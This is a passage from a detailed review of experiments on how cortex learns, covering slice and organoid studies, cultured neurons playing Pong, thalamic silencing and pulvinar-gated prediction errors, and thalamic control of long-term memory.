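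Training changed the spontaneous bouts of activity, which Liu and Buonomano had not expected. Within each training group, these bouts resembled the responses to red light, even when the bouts and responses were recorded in different slices. Complementary learning systems theory assigns replay to the hippocampus, but this cortical tissue replayed an experience by itself. Each slice had learned only one pattern, so the experiment could not show whether such replay protects older knowledge.

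A learning rule confined to the cortex could produce such replay. Asabuki and Fukai (2025), in *Predictive learning rules generate a cortical-like replay of probabilistic sensory experiences*, simulated a network in which the synapses on each cell learn to predict that cell's response. When they removed the input, the network reactivated the patterns it had learned, and the more common ones were more active. The model explains how often each pattern returns better than it explains the timing in the slices, because its groups of cells do not trigger one another in sequence.

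Some cells in the slices responded to the absence of the blue light. Of 28 unlabelled cells from the 370 ms group, 7 responded more strongly to red alone than to red followed by blue. Their extra response peaked about 265 ms after the blue light should have started. Liu and Buonomano interpret this as a prediction error, although a slice receives no feedback from higher cortical areas, the usual source of predictions in predictive coding. The result partly answers O'Reilly and colleagues' objection about missing error cells, but Liu and Buonomano did not test whether these 7 cells guide learning.

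To find out what had changed, Liu and Buonomano compared cells that responded to red light with cells that responded to blue. In untrained slices, the two kinds fired together during spontaneous bouts of activity. After training with the long gap, the red-responsive cells led by about 31 milliseconds. The two kinds were usually too far apart for the team to measure connections between them, so it measured connections between red-responsive cells and their unlabelled neighbours. Connections from the red-responsive cells were stronger than those running back, but this comparison rests on five connections in one direction and seven in the other. This asymmetry can explain why one group of cells fires first, but the 31-millisecond lead is much shorter than the 370-millisecond gap. Liu and Buonomano suspect that inhibitory connections must change as well.

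Light replaced the loops in their supply role, and the tissue still learned. The blue light was also the only feedback on whether the tissue's prediction had been right. This is good evidence that cortical circuits contain a complete rule for learning simple intervals. Results were consistent across seven batches of slices. The analysis was blind, but the person recording knew which training each slice had received.

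Liu and Buonomano describe the circuits as standalone cortex, but they report only that they used halved brain sections containing the two areas, not whether they trimmed away the tissue beneath. In a mouse, a section at that level can include hippocampus and thalamus. Liu and Buonomano also caution that cortex in a living animal may not be able to learn intervals without input from other areas.

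### A learning rule tested in the hippocampus

The slice experiment identified stronger connections, but not the rule that had strengthened them. In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) directly tested one candidate, the temporal-derivative rule from O'Reilly's theory.

Jang and colleagues divided a 200-millisecond window in half. In each half they either stimulated the incoming axons at 25 pulses per second and injected a small current into the receiving cell, or stimulated them at 50 pulses per second and injected a large current. They repeated the window ten times, then measured the strength of the connection half an hour later.

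This design separates the theories because their rules give different results for the same activity. Suppose low activity is 1 and high activity is 2 in both cells, and low is followed by high. A simple Hebbian rule adds the products *x* · *y* from the two halves, which gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The temporal-derivative rule subtracts the first product from the second, which gives 4 − 1 = 3.

| Activity in the two halves | Hebbian rule | Temporal-derivative rule | Measured strength (1 = no change) | Cells |
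|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 5 | 3 | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| High, then low | 5 | −3 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| Low throughout | 2 | 0 | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| High throughout | 8 | 0 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

The same total activity strengthened connections in one order and weakened them in the other, which the simple Hebbian rule cannot explain. This contrast is the best supported part of the result, with the two averages differing by 0.69 (standard error about 0.18). The claim that steady activity changes nothing is less certain. Both steady conditions ended slightly above 1, and the average was 0.33 higher after rising activity than after steady high activity (standard error about 0.17). Still, the Hebbian rule predicts the largest increase for steady high activity, and the data show no sign of this.

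The receiving cells often fired less than the team intended, and some stayed excited without firing. The rates of 25 and 50 per second therefore apply only to the incoming axons. The experiment also did not test O'Reilly's proposed mechanism, in which a fast and a slow enzyme compete.

More importantly, the tissue came from the hippocampus, not the neocortex. The team stimulated the axons that run from CA3 to CA1, after removing CA3. O'Reilly presents the result as evidence for how the neocortex learns, and describes the tissue only as a widely used preparation. If Byrnes is right that the two tissues run versions of one algorithm, the result should also hold in the neocortex, and Jang and colleagues expect the same rule in both. But this remains an untested hypothesis until someone repeats the experiment with neocortical cells.

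O'Reilly's account of credit assignment requires two-way connections, but the stimulated axons ran only one way. The experiment therefore supports a rule for single connections without showing that the rule can assign credit across a network. The slices also contained no pulvinar, so the experimenters supplied the two phases themselves.

### Cultured neurons that play Pong

In experiments where tissue acts on a simulated world, the tissue has to do more than predict its input, because its own activity affects what input it receives next. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes early systems in which cultured neurons steered a simulated animal and, later, an aircraft in a flight simulator.

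The best-known recent case is DishBrain, a system built by the company Cortical Labs and its collaborators and described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022). The team grew mouse or human cortical neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and activity in other regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down. The whole culture received a brief, regular burst of stimulation after a hit and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss. The team reasoned that neurons organize themselves to make their input predictable, so the cultures should come to avoid misses.

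The team compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the following 15. Rallies became longer in both mouse cultures (*t* = 6.15, 101 sessions) and human cultures (*t* = 10.44, 138 sessions). If each session counts as one observation, the average gains were about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations of the change. Counting sessions this way overstates the certainty, because they came from only 9 mouse and 11 human cultures. The human cultures also started out worse than the controls, which makes their gain look larger. In the later 15 minutes, however, both mouse and human cultures outperformed all the controls: chips without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle moved by random noise.

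A second experiment varied the feedback. Cultures improved within a session when unpredictable stimulation followed a miss. They did not improve significantly when a miss was followed only by silence and a new serve, or when the ball simply bounced back and play continued, so information about the ball was not enough to produce the improvement. Performance also did not rise significantly over three days of testing, so there is no sign that the cultures built on the previous day's gains.

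Many neuroscientists objected to how the paper described these results. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty of them described a widespread negative reaction among scientists. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, to mean responsiveness to sensory input, and agreed that the field needs shared definitions. In comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the results interesting but simple circuit responses.

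A culture's better score at simulated Pong does not necessarily mean that its neurons have learned. *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory* (Strong and colleagues, 2024) reports that a non-living gel also improved at the game, because the material retains traces of past stimulation. Kagan and colleagues had tested chips without neurons and found no improvement, so their equipment alone does not explain the cultures' better scores. But the gel result shows that a material with some memory can improve at this game without anything like a cortical learning rule.

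Feedback could also raise the score through a simple process that gives the tissue no information about what it did wrong. Suppose a culture can settle into ten patterns of activity, only one of which produces good play, and each burst of unpredictable stimulation puts it into one of the ten at random. If bursts follow only misses, the culture will change pattern about ten times on average before it reaches the good one, and will then mostly stay there. The Pong results do not rule out this process, which counts as adaptation even though no connection receives information about the direction in which it should change.

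### Organoids that balance a pole

In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a 2024 preprint, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, gave cortical organoids a harder control task with more elaborate feedback. They connected 16 mouse organoids to a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. The rate of stimulation at two neurons signalled the pole's angle, and the firing of two others pushed the cart left or right. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees. If an organoid's average performance over its last 5 attempts fell below its average over the last 20, it received a brief training signal at some of 5 to 12 other neurons.

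The team counted a 15-minute training cycle as proficient if the organoid balanced the pole for longer than a threshold based on the best 1% of results from a random controller. In experiments that alternated between kinds of training, organoids were proficient in 3 of 131 cycles without a training signal (2.3%), 3 of 68 with randomly chosen signals (4.4%), and 21 of 92 with signals chosen by a reinforcement-learning program (22.8%). In separate experiments that used only the program's signals, they were proficient in 64 of 141 cycles (45.4%).

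UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), which announced the journal version, compares 4.5% under random training with 46% under adaptive training. If these figures correspond to those in the preprint, they come from two different schedules, and part of the gap may be due to the schedule or the organoids used. The fairer comparison is 4.4% with 22.8%, which is still about a fivefold difference.

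This difference is harder to attribute to random jolts, since both conditions stimulated the tissue after poor performance. The adaptive signals were better because the program kept a value for each pair of training neurons and raised it when balancing improved after it had stimulated that pair. Much of the credit assignment therefore took place in the computer. The program did much the same job that Doya assigns to the basal ganglia, with stimulation of the organoid as its actions.

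UC Santa Cruz quotes two scientists who draw different conclusions from the study. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who did not take part in it, notes that the tissue had no dopamine, body or senses, and concludes that "the capacity for adaptive computation is intrinsic to cortical tissue itself". David Haussler, one of the study's leaders, thinks that long-term learning will probably require organoids that include several brain regions. The organoids' performance returned to baseline after 45 minutes of rest, which favours Haussler's view.

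Both could be right. Hengen's conclusion holds for the capacity to change under stimulation, which the experiment demonstrates, but not for the capacity to work out which changes would help, because the software did that. People also chose the input and output neurons, and picked new ones if an organoid never balanced the pole for more than 10 seconds in its first cycle. "Goal-directed" therefore describes the whole apparatus better than it describes the organoid alone, whose only access to the goal was through the signals the program sent it.

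Researchers have not agreed on how much of this counts as learning. *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control*, a review of brain-inspired hardware, treats measurable learning in living-neuron systems as not yet achieved, and lists inconsistent cultures and poor reproducibility among the obstacles.

### Harder tests for isolated cortex

The experiment with light comes closest of these to testing whether neocortex can learn by its own rules, because it used no program to select changes and the tissue had kept its local wiring. The learned timing was still present when the team recorded, one to six hours after training. But the experimenters delivered two clean signals to separate groups of cells, thousands of times at a fixed interval. A cortex in a living animal has to learn which of many inputs belong together, often from far fewer examples.

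The task was also simple enough to solve with direct connections between cells. If cells that respond to red light come to excite their neighbours after a delay, red light will produce a late response without any cell learning a new feature of the input. Most theories of cortical learning address the harder problem of credit assignment across several layers of cells, and no experiment has shown a slice solving it.

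An experimenter could test this with a third colour. Suppose blue light follows red alone or green alone, but never red and green together. Consider a cell that adds its inputs, which arrive through direct connections of strength *w*_red and *w*_green, and fires when the total exceeds a positive threshold θ. To predict the blue light it needs *w*_red > θ and *w*_green > θ, but then *w*_red + *w*_green > θ too, so the cell also fires when both colours appear. Other cells would therefore have to learn to detect the combination and suppress the response, and the learning process would have to select those cells. A slice that learned this task would be much stronger evidence for credit assignment within the cortex.

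A slice's failure to learn would be harder to interpret. The slice has lost its connections with distant cortical areas as well as its loops, so it might fail because it is cut off from other cortex. It was also removed from the brain within a week of birth and has developed without normal sensory input.

Time in culture can also mislead in the opposite direction. Over several weeks, slices form new synapses and adjust their excitability until they generate bouts of activity on their own. We therefore can't infer from slices that stay active without a thalamus how an adult cortex behaves when it suddenly loses thalamic input.

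## What happens to cortex when the thalamus is silenced

To test how an intact adult cortex depends on the thalamus, experimenters have to silence the thalamus suddenly, and most use light. In one common method, they put a light-sensitive protein into inhibitory axons that end in the thalamus, so that a flash makes these axons inhibit nearby thalamic cells. The effect begins within milliseconds, far too soon for other circuits to take over. Most of these experiments use animals that have already learned a task, so they show how the thalamus affects cortical activity. Only a few silence the thalamus while the animal is learning.

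### Activity that lasts through a delay

*Maintenance of persistent activity in a frontal thalamocortical loop* (Guo, Inagaki and colleagues, 2017) examines short-term memory in mice. A pole appeared in one of two positions beside the mouse's whiskers for about a second. The mouse then waited 1.2 or 1.3 seconds for a tone and licked left or right to report where the pole had been. During the wait, many cells in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a frontal area, fire differently depending on which way the mouse is about to lick. A single neuron's response to its input fades within about ten milliseconds, so a circuit has to sustain this activity. Many models assume that cortical cells sustain it by exciting one another.

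When light cut thalamic firing to 2% of normal, firing in the frontal area fell to 6% of normal, measured between 20 and 120 milliseconds after the light came on. Firing dropped in 309 of 314 cells. Frontal firing began to fall about 5 milliseconds after thalamic firing did. An effect travelling through the neighbouring primary motor cortex would have taken more than 14 milliseconds, so the thalamus must excite the frontal area directly.

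Activity in any patch of cortex might collapse if it suddenly lost thousands of inputs. To check this, Guo and colleagues silenced two cortical areas that also send many axons to the frontal area, and measured how far the voltage of frontal cells fell in each case.

| Input silenced | Silenced cells that project to the frontal area (at least) | Average fall in voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Thalamus | 16,558 | 18.7 mV |
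| Primary motor cortex | 26,599 | 3.3 mV |
| Same frontal area in the other hemisphere | 38,062 | 1.4 mV |

Per silenced cell, the thalamus had about 9 times the effect of the motor cortex and about 30 times that of the other hemisphere. These ratios are rough because frontal cells that stop firing also stop exciting one another, which reduces firing further. But they rule out the idea that the frontal area fails whenever it loses a large input.

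Guo and colleagues used light 20 times weaker to test whether the thalamus is only the area's main source of excitation or also affects what the frontal cells represent. Average firing fell by only 1.2 spikes per second, but the difference in firing between left and right trials shrank by about a third. Of the 83 cells whose firing changed significantly, 32 fired more, which would be surprising if every cell had lost the same amount of excitation.

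Uniform input from the thalamus could still explain much of this. Suppose a cell's firing grows with the square of its input, and the input is 3 on left trials and 2 on right trials. The cell then fires at 9 and 4, a difference of 5. If 1 unit of that input comes from the thalamus on every trial, silencing the thalamus lowers the firing to 4 and 1. The difference shrinks to 3, although the lost input carried no information about direction. Other cells could fire more because the inhibitory cells around them have lost thalamic input too. Guo and colleagues compared their data with simulated circuits and could rule out linear models, but not non-linear ones in which the thalamus excites all frontal cells alike. They say a decisive test will require controlling the thalamic cells that prefer left separately from those that prefer right.

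In the two thalamic nuclei on which the team concentrated, 69% of 295 cells distinguished between left and right, about the same share as in the frontal cortex. Silencing the frontal cortex cut firing in these nuclei to 25% of normal. The unaffected cells distinguished poorly between the two directions, so the thalamus probably gets its information about direction from the cortex. The memory therefore seems to depend on excitation that travels around the whole loop between cortex and thalamus.

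This dependence makes experiments that silence the thalamus during learning harder to interpret. Under the simple Hebbian rule, if activity on both sides of a connection falls to 6% of normal, the change in its strength falls to 0.36% of normal, even if the rule operates entirely within the cortex.

### How general the dependence is

*Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* reports that cells in both sensory and motor cortex cannot maintain their activity without thalamic drive, so this dependence extends beyond the frontal area. The paper also suggests that connections within the cortex may be necessary. The light used to silence cortex acted most strongly on the upper layers, whereas the cells that project to the thalamus lie in the deep layers. When activity collapses under this light, the cells may therefore have lost excitation from other cortical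 cells as well as from the thalamus.

Other parts of the frontal lobe also depend on the thalamus to hold memories over a delay. *Central Thalamic-Medial Prefrontal Control of Adaptive Responding in the Rat*, a review, describes an experiment by Bolkan and colleagues in which mice had to remember which arm of a maze they had just visited. Signals from the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus to the prefrontal cortex supported firing during the delay, while signals in the other direction supported the choice that followed. The effect of silencing the nucleus depended on the length of the delay, so the mice had not simply lost the ability to run the maze.

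The frontal cortex can replace lost input from the touch cortex more easily than lost input from the thalamus. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* reports that silencing the touch cortex while a stimulus was present weakened information about the stimulus in the frontal area. The information then recovered, presumably because it also arrived by other routes. Silencing the touch cortex during the delay had little effect on that information. Frontal activity required thalamic input, whether it was related to the stimulus, the choice or the action.

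*A transthalamic pathway crucial for perception* tested a narrower target, the route from the primary touch cortex through the higher-order thalamus to other cortical areas. Blocking this route during the delay impaired performance on a whisker task. The researchers suggest that the secondary touch cortex simply lost the input it needs to sustain its activity. They restricted the block to particular parts of the trial and checked that it did not disturb whisker movements. These controls rule out a failure to move or to report the choice, but not a loss of excitation.

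If the higher-order thalamus combines signals before passing them on, blocking it would remove the result of a computation as well as a source of drive. A 2026 review, *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception*, describes recordings in which single cells of the posteromedial nucleus, the higher-order nucleus for touch, combine signals from the cortex with signals from below the cortex. Depending on when the signals arrive, the cells might act as AND gates, which fire only if they receive both, or as OR gates, which fire if they receive either. In the notation used earlier, an AND gate is a simple form of G(*y*), because what returns to the cortex depends on a step in the thalamus. Complete silencing would have much the same effect whether the cells were gates or plain relays.

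### Whether steady excitation would be enough

Experiments on reaching suggest that the motor cortex depends on the timing of its input from the thalamus as well as the excitation it supplies, so background excitation alone may not be enough to replace it. *Revisiting the “Paradox of Stereotaxic Surgery”*, a review, describes mice that reached with a paw while experimenters manipulated the motor thalamus or its axons in the motor cortex. Silencing the thalamus disrupted both the pattern of cortical activity and the path of the paw.

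The experimenters also stimulated thalamic axons in the cortex at different rates. At 4 pulses per second, each pulse knocked the reach off course. At 10, the paw oscillated as if in a tremor, and at 40 it hardly moved. They found that thalamic activity and the current state of the cortex both helped predict how cortical activity would change next, and concluded that several interacting regions generate the movement.

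The stimulation shows that badly timed input does harm. But it added pulses to a thalamus that was still sending its own signals, so it did not test whether steady drive could replace those signals. That test would require silencing the thalamic cells and then exciting their axons at a constant rate. If the animal could still reach, the motor thalamus would need to supply only steady excitation for the movement.

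More recent modelling also supports a continuous contribution from outside the motor cortex. Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026), in *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, built networks that combined artificial connections with the firing rates of recorded motor cortex cells. The networks reproduced the cells' sequence of states during a reach, and the changes of state came from outside input rather than from processing within the motor cortex. Some of that input could, however, come from other cortical areas.

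The thalamus can change how prefrontal cells interact without making them fire more. Schmitt and colleagues (2017) studied this in mice that had to remember which of two rules applied before choosing between conflicting targets. *The Anatomical and Functional Heterogeneity of the Mediodorsal Thalamus* summarizes the results as showing that input from the mediodorsal nucleus strengthened the links between prefrontal cells but did not determine what each cell responded to. The nucleus itself carried information about time but not about which rule applied.

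These links are functional connections, meaning the influence that one cell's firing has on another's at that moment. They can strengthen without any lasting change at a synapse. Similarly, in Wang and Halassa's equation for prefrontal memory, thalamic input multiplies the strength of existing connections.

Two results suggest that the mediodorsal nucleus does more than excite the prefrontal cortex. According to *The Contribution of Thalamic Nuclei in Salience Processing*, making the nucleus more excitable improved both the prefrontal representation of the rule and the animals' performance, while making the prefrontal cortex itself more excitable reduced the information about the rule.

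*Thalamic circuits for independent control of prefrontal signal and noise* reports that activating the nucleus in mice strengthened functional connections in the prefrontal cortex and lowered its firing rates. The strengthening depended on VIP cells, which mainly inhibit other inhibitory cells and so release pyramidal cells from inhibition. When the experimenters suppressed the VIP cells, the thalamus no longer strengthened the connections, but baseline firing stayed the same. The sizes of the strengthening and the drop in firing were also unrelated, which suggests that separate circuits produce them.

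This is better evidence that the thalamus controls cortical computation than that it does the computing itself. The prefrontal cells hold the rule, and the thalamus affects how well they hold it. A programmer could reproduce this in software by multiplying the cortical connections by a number that changes over time, but specifying what sets that number would be harder.

### Prediction errors that depend on the pulvinar

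Several theories of cortical learning rely on prediction errors, so it matters whether the cortex can produce these without the thalamus. Furutachi, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors*, tested this in mice that ran through a virtual corridor whose walls showed two striped patterns in the order A, B, A, B. The mice ran through the corridor about 90 times a day for five days. On the sixth day, a new pattern, C, replaced the last B on 10% of runs, and later on every run.

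Cells in layers 2 and 3 of the primary visual cortex responded more strongly to C when it was unexpected than when the mice had become used to it. They also responded more strongly to the familiar pattern A when it appeared in the wrong place, so novelty alone does not explain the effect.

#### Amplification instead of subtraction

According to predictive coding, the error should be C minus B if C appears where the mouse expects B, and C minus A if it appears where the mouse expects A. Furutachi and colleagues presented C in both places and compared the responses cell by cell. The responses were nearly the same (correlation 0.91), and the extra response due to surprise was also similar (correlation 0.80).

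This comparison alone is weaker evidence against predictive coding than it looks, because predictive coding needs separate cells for unexpectedly present and unexpectedly missing features. The cells for unexpectedly present features might respond to C in the same way in both places, and only the cells for missing features would show whether A or B was missing. But the team did find cells that responded when an expected pattern failed to appear, and these cells were not active when a different pattern took its place, which is when predictive coding most clearly requires them to respond.

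The team instead saw selective amplification. Cells that responded mainly to C responded even more strongly when C was unexpected, while cells that responded to several patterns did not.

#### Silencing and imitating the pulvinar signal

Axons from the pulvinar were also more active when a pattern was unexpected, whichever pattern it was. Using light to silence these axons where they end in the visual cortex reduced the responses to unexpected patterns (*P* < 0.0001) but had no significant effect on responses to expected ones. Silencing VIP cells in the visual cortex had the same selective effect.

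A general loss of excitation in the visual cortex should have reduced its responses to expected patterns too. Those responses may have fallen slightly, since the tests gave *P* values of 0.074 and 0.088, close to the usual threshold of 0.05. But the cells that lost most were those with the largest response to surprise, regardless of how strongly they responded to the pattern overall, which is evidence against a general loss. The experiment also controlled for effects through the pulvinar's other targets, including the striatum, which kept their input because the light acted on axons in the visual cortex. The light only partly silenced the axons, so the experiment probably underestimates how much the response to surprise depends on them.

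Furutachi and colleagues then tried to produce the signal artificially, which most silencing experiments don't do. They changed the activity of particular cells while the mice saw a pattern they expected.

| Manipulation | Effect on responses in the visual cortex |
|---|---|
| Excite pulvinar axons | Broadly weaker (*P* = 0.0002) |
| Excite VIP cells | No significant change (*P* = 0.18) |
| Excite both | Stronger in the cells most selective for the pattern (*P* = 0.039) |
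| Excite pulvinar axons and silence somatostatin cells | Stronger in the cells most selective for the pattern (*P* = 0.031) |

Somatostatin cells inhibit the dendrites of pyramidal cells. The pulvinar excites pyramidal cells, but it also excites about 16% of somatostatin cells, which cancel its effect. VIP cells inhibit these somatostatin cells. The pulvinar can therefore amplify a visual response only when VIP cells are also active.

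The artificial signal contained no information about A, B or C, because the light excited the labelled axons together, yet the visual cortex amplified the correct cells. This suggests that the content of the response comes from the visual input and the cortical circuit, while the pulvinar and VIP cells determine when to amplify it. Such a signal fits a teaching role better than a computing one. That interpretation would change if the pulvinar itself detected that the pattern was unexpected. Furutachi and colleagues leave open whether it does, and the pattern might instead be compared with what was expected in the visual cortex or in the hippocampal system, which represents where the animal is.

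#### What is left of cortex-only predictive coding

The standard version of predictive coding does not easily explain either finding. Individual cells in the upper layers do not seem to subtract the prediction from the input, and their response to surprise depends on a structure that is not in the theory's equations. But Furutachi and colleagues accept that other brain areas, or the combined activity of many cells in the visual cortex, may still encode the difference between prediction and input.

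Predictive coding could also include the pulvinar while keeping the errors in the cortex. The pulvinar might adjust the σ² terms, which weight the input against the prediction, so that a surprising input counts for more. The theory would still describe learning within the cortex, but it would need a signal from outside it, and a complete account would have to specify how the brain calculates that signal.

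The results do not clearly favour O'Reilly's pulvinar theory either. He expects stronger bursts after unexpected events, and the pulvinar axons were more active after them. But his theory also requires the pulvinar to represent the outcome in detail, and its response to surprise was broad. The experiment also used calcium imaging, which is too slow to separate a prediction from an outcome that arrives a tenth of a second later.

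As the mice got used to C, their responses to it declined, so they had learned to expect it. Furutachi and colleagues did not test whether mice still learn this when the pulvinar is silent. The experiment therefore links the thalamus to a signal that could guide learning, but does not show that learning needs the thalamus.

### Permission for synapses to strengthen

Experiments on the touch cortex bear more directly on the learning rule. Gambino and colleagues reported in 2014 that repeatedly stimulating a mouse's whiskers strengthened synapses on pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, and that silencing the posteromedial nucleus prevented this. Williams and Holtmaat (2019) proposed that the nucleus permits the strengthening through disinhibition. *COALIA*, a computer model of human brain waves, includes a disinhibitory circuit. Input from the thalamus or from other cortical areas excites VIP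 cells, which inhibit somatostatin cells, and this makes the dendrites of pyramidal cells easier to excite.

The thalamus may be able to open the gate by itself in the touch cortex, but it seems to need a second signal in the visual cortex, since Furutachi and colleagues found that pulvinar axons excited only a few VIP cells there.

In later work from Holtmaat's laboratory, *Thalamocortical feedback selectively controls pyramidal neuron excitability*, Brandalise, Chéreau and colleagues (2025) recorded from dendrites in slices of mouse touch cortex. Input from the posteromedial nucleus changed the voltage by an average of 6.5 millivolts in cells whose upper dendrites spread widely and 2.8 millivolts in neighbouring cells whose upper dendrites are narrow.

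When this input arrived together with input from the motor cortex, the wide cells often produced NMDA spikes, which are large local voltage changes that depend on NMDA receptors. These receptors open fully only when a synapse receives a signal and the dendrite is already excited. They also trigger many forms of synaptic strengthening, so the nucleus could help determine which synapses can change. Input from the nucleus also closed channels through which potassium normally leaks out of the dendrite, which made the cell easier to excite for longer. The other long-range inputs the team tested did not do this.

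A simple way to express permission is to multiply the Hebbian rule by a thalamic signal *m*:

Δ*w* = *m* · ε · *x* · *y*

When *m* is 0, the connection does not change, however active its two cells are. The signal determines whether learning happens, but not which connections should strengthen more than others. This is a modest teaching role, because *m* does not have to carry an error.

The same result could arise without any special signal. Strengthening needs a well-excited dendrite, and silencing the thalamus removes excitation. In that case *m* would stay at 1, while *y*, understood as the dendrite's local activity, would fall. The thalamus would be supplying excitation, and strong input from another source should work equally well.

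Zhang and Bruno (2019), in *High-order thalamic inputs to primary somatosensory cortex are stronger and longer lasting*, compared input from the posteromedial nucleus of the thalamus with two cortical sources of feedback to the touch cortex of rats. The thalamic input excited cells in layers 2 and 3 more strongly than the relatively weak cortical inputs did, and could keep them excited for up to a second. When the researchers silenced the cell bodies in the nucleus but still stimulated its axons, the first response survived and the lasting one disappeared. The lasting response must therefore depend on the thalamic cells continuing to fire, perhaps because excitation circulates through the loop between thalamus and cortex.

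Neither this finding nor the potassium mechanism rules out the simpler explanation. Both show that the thalamus is good at exciting dendrites, and Brandalise and colleagues measured excitability, not lasting changes in synapses. A direct control would silence the posteromedial nucleus during whisker stimulation and use another input to bring the dendrites to their usual voltage for the usual time. If the synapses still strengthened, the cortex would need the excitation, but it would not have to come from the thalamus.

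### Selecting memories that last

The thalamus can also affect learning over weeks. In *Anteromedial Thalamus Gates the Selection & Stabilization of Long-Term Memories*, Toader, Regalado and colleagues (2023) trained mice for five days to distinguish virtual surroundings that predicted sugar water from others that predicted a puff of air. The mice could not learn the difference if the team silenced the hippocampus during training, and they still needed the hippocampus to recall it the next day. After three weeks, recall depended on the anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the midline of the frontal lobe, instead of the hippocampus.

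The team then silenced cells in the anteromedial thalamus that project to the cingulate cortex, but only during training. The mice learned normally and remembered the difference soon afterwards. Weeks later, their memory was much worse than that of control mice. A second experiment gave the same result with a simpler task, in which mice learned to fear a place where they had received shocks. Weeks later, control mice froze 64% of the time, and mice whose thalamic cells had been silenced froze 39% of the time.

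Early recall depends on the hippocampus, so normal early performance does not show that the cingulate cortex was working properly during training. As in the earlier supply explanation, the cingulate cortex could have received too little excitation to form its own record of the event. The problem would have gone unnoticed until the mice came to rely on the cingulate cortex for recall several weeks later.

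An experiment that boosted the thalamic cells provides better evidence against it. Toader and colleagues trained mice in two surroundings, one with a large reward and one with a small reward. Normally the mice learned both but remembered only the large-reward surroundings weeks later. When the team used a light-sensitive protein during training to make the thalamic cells easier to excite, without forcing them to fire, the mice also remembered the small-reward surroundings. On an index where 0 means no discrimination, they scored 0.74 for these surroundings, compared with 0.03 for control mice.

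To test whether any extra excitation of the cingulate cortex would help, the team boosted its input from the retrosplenial cortex, another area near the midline. These mice had a memory score of only 0.02. Of the learning experiments, this control comes closest to ruling out a general lack of excitation as the explanation. But the comparison is fair only if both boosts affected the cingulate cortex similarly, and the memory scores don't measure that.

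Recordings in all three structures suggest that the thalamus helps cingulate cells keep a preference for the large-reward surroundings. The hippocampus represented the two surroundings about equally. Thalamic cells already favoured the large-reward surroundings during training, while cingulate cells did so only on day 34. Thalamic and cingulate activity became more closely related over the weeks, most strongly on day 20. Cingulate cells whose activity matched that of thalamic cells on day 20 were more likely to keep their preference two weeks later. When the team silenced the thalamic projection during training, cingulate cells later lost some of their preference and much of their coordinated timing.

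If this account is right, the thalamus has a teaching role usually attributed to replay in complementary learning systems theory. The hippocampus stores both events, and the thalamus helps determine which one the cortex keeps. The thalamic signal must reflect importance and arrive during the original experience, since silencing the thalamus at that stage was enough to weaken the later memory.

Other thalamic nuclei can affect old memories in the opposite way. In *An inhibitory hippocampal–thalamic pathway modulates remote memory retrieval*, Vetere, Xia and colleagues (2021) found that mice could recall old memories only if a neighbouring nucleus, the anterodorsal, became less active. A general loss of excitation cannot explain this requirement. The finding concerns recall rather than storage, so it does not contradict Toader and colleagues.

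Newer work from the laboratory behind the cingulate experiments suggests that the thalamus itself has to change. *Thalamocortical transcriptional gates coordinate memory stabilization* (2025) compared memories that mice kept with memories they forgot, and found successive waves of gene activity in the thalamus and cortex. Priya Rajasethupathy, who heads the laboratory, contrasts this with older models in which a memory molecule works like an on/off switch. Rockefeller University's *How the brain decides what to remember* notes that such a switch could not explain why some memories last for weeks and others for a lifetime.

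According to The Transmitter's *To persist, memories surf molecular waves from thalamus to cortex*, thalamic cells turned on genes linked to synaptic plasticity, while cingulate cells turned on genes that alter how DNA is packaged. In the days and weeks after training, mice that lacked either the CAMTA1 or the TCF4 gene in the thalamus had trouble recalling what they had learned.

If the cortex can keep a memory only when the thalamus undergoes lasting changes, then *m* is partly a product of learning. Someone rebuilding the algorithm would have to specify how the thalamus learns which memories to support, as well as how the cortex responds. But the missing genes might also make thalamic cells less active, which would deprive the cingulate cortex of its normal excitation. Experimenters could test this by restoring normal firing in the affected cells with light. If the mice still forgot, the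 loss of plasticity in the thalamus would be the more likely cause.

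## What happens to learning when the basal ganglia or the cortex is damaged

Silencing the thalamus often stops the cortex from firing, so a failure to learn is hard to interpret. Damage to the striatum, the input structure of the basal ganglia, is easier to interpret because the striatum does not excite the cortex directly. Experimenters can also compare damage before training with damage afterwards. If animals cannot learn a task without a structure, but can still perform it when they lose the structure after training, the structure contributes something specific to learning.

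### Rewarding chosen cells in the cortex

When a rat learns to press a lever, connections may change in its cortex, striatum, brainstem or spinal cord. Recordings can show that cortical cells changed, but the behaviour may not depend on those cells. A brain–machine interface removes this uncertainty. Electrodes record a few cortical cells, a computer turns their firing into a sound or a cursor movement, and the animal gets a reward when the sound or cursor reaches a target. Orsborn and Carmena (2013) explain in *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* that the experimenter decides which cells control the sound or cursor and how they do so. The animal can succeed only if those cells change their firing.

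The design does not show which connections changed. The chosen cells may fire differently because their own synapses have changed or because another area now sends them different input, and Orsborn and Carmena list this as an open question. Animals can also find indirect strategies. In one experiment that Orsborn and Carmena describe, the subjects reached the desired target by planning movements towards a different one.

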